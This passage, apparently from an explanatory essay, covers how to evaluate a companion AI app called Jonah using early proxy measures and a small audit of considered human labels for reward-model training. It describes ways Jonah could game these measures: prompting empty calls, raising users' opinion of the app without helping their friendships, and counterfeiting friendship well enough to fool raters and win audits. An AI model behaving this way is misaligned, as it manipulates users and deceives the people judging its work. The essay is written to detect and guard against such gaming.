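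A company could use the same method to test a new version of Jonah. Suppose that among earlier users, each additional weekly call to a friend in the first month was associated with a spring verdict 5 points higher. If the new version raises the average from two weekly calls to four, the company can predict by February that the average spring verdict will be 10 points higher.

The method is valid only if the early measures capture everything about the new version that affects the later result. Write W for the version of the app, S for the early measures and Y for the spring verdict. The assumption is

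P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

That is, once the company knows Mara's early measures, knowing which version she used does not help it predict what she will say in the spring. The link between S and Y must also be the same for new users as for the earlier users whose data were used to estimate it.

A similar assumption failed in medicine. After a heart attack, patients with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, and doctors had drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. Two of these drugs improved that early sign but killed people in some other way. In a large trial, 63 of the 755 patients taking one of the two died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

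Jonah could break the assumption less dramatically. If he reminds Mara to make a two-minute call every Sunday just to raise the number of calls, they may do little for her friendships. He could also make her think better of the app without changing how often she calls anyone, and her spring verdict would then improve for a reason the early measures leave out. Calls were a good sign among earlier users partly because nobody was trying to produce them, so the danger grows if the company trains Jonah to increase the number of calls instead of only using that number to compare two versions.

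Athey and colleagues describe ways to check the assumption and to limit how far off the estimate could be. The simplest precaution for a company is to wait for the real spring verdicts of at least some users and compare them with the February predictions. The company still has to pay for long-term follow-up, but of far fewer people, and it can avoid delaying every decision.

### A few considered labels as an audit

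All these shortcuts need some real considered judgments to check them against. This suggests that a company could train on quick labels and collect considered ones for only a small sample of conversations, to find out where the quick labels go wrong.

Mixing the two kinds of label in one training set would waste much of the money. If the company spends $50,000 on each, it gets 500 considered labels and about 38,000 quick ones. The considered labels will barely affect a reward model that weights all labels equally. Banerjee and colleagues found a similar problem when they divided $13,000 between human and AI-generated data. The mixture nearly always did worse than the better source alone.

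Suppose the company instead spends $70,000 on about 54,000 quick labels and $30,000 on 300 considered ones, for conversations that also have quick ratings. With 300 labels it can estimate a percentage to within 5 or 6 points, which is more than enough to notice a 20-point gap. It can then check which kinds of conversation produce the gap. If people almost never change their verdict on recipes and computer code but often do on companionship, the company can keep using quick ratings for recipes and code. It could spend next year's labeling money on companionship conversations, or stop rewarding users' approval of them.

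There is some evidence that a little human checking can improve training data a lot if it is aimed at the right examples. In *RLTHF* (2025), an AI model labelled everything and people corrected only the 6 or 7 per cent of labels that seemed most likely to need it. Models trained on the result did better than models trained entirely on human labels, and better than models that used the same number of human labels chosen at random. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a reward model's training data barely improved the model, while carefully selecting comparisons, guided by a small share that humans had checked, improved it a lot. Both papers used ordinary human labels, so neither shows that considered labels would work as well.

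Choosing cases by where the AI seems unsure can also miss convincing counterfeits. The AI labeller and the quick rater may both confidently approve a good imitation of friendship, so nobody sends it for a second look. An audit should therefore include some conversations chosen at random. It should also include some of the highest-scoring ones, because a random sample can easily miss a rare counterfeit that training would make common.

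The company also has to avoid using the audit to pick a winner. Suppose it has 20 equally good versions of Jonah, each of which would get a considered yes from 40 per cent of users. If it splits 1,000 considered labels evenly among them, each version gets 50, and the top scorer will get about 53 per cent by luck alone. Releasing that version would do no harm, but the company would wrongly believe it had made an improvement. If some versions are better at winning over careful judges without being better friends, choosing the top scorer favours those versions. Having 50 new raters judge only the chosen version would correct the lucky score for another $5,000, but those raters could be won over in the same way.
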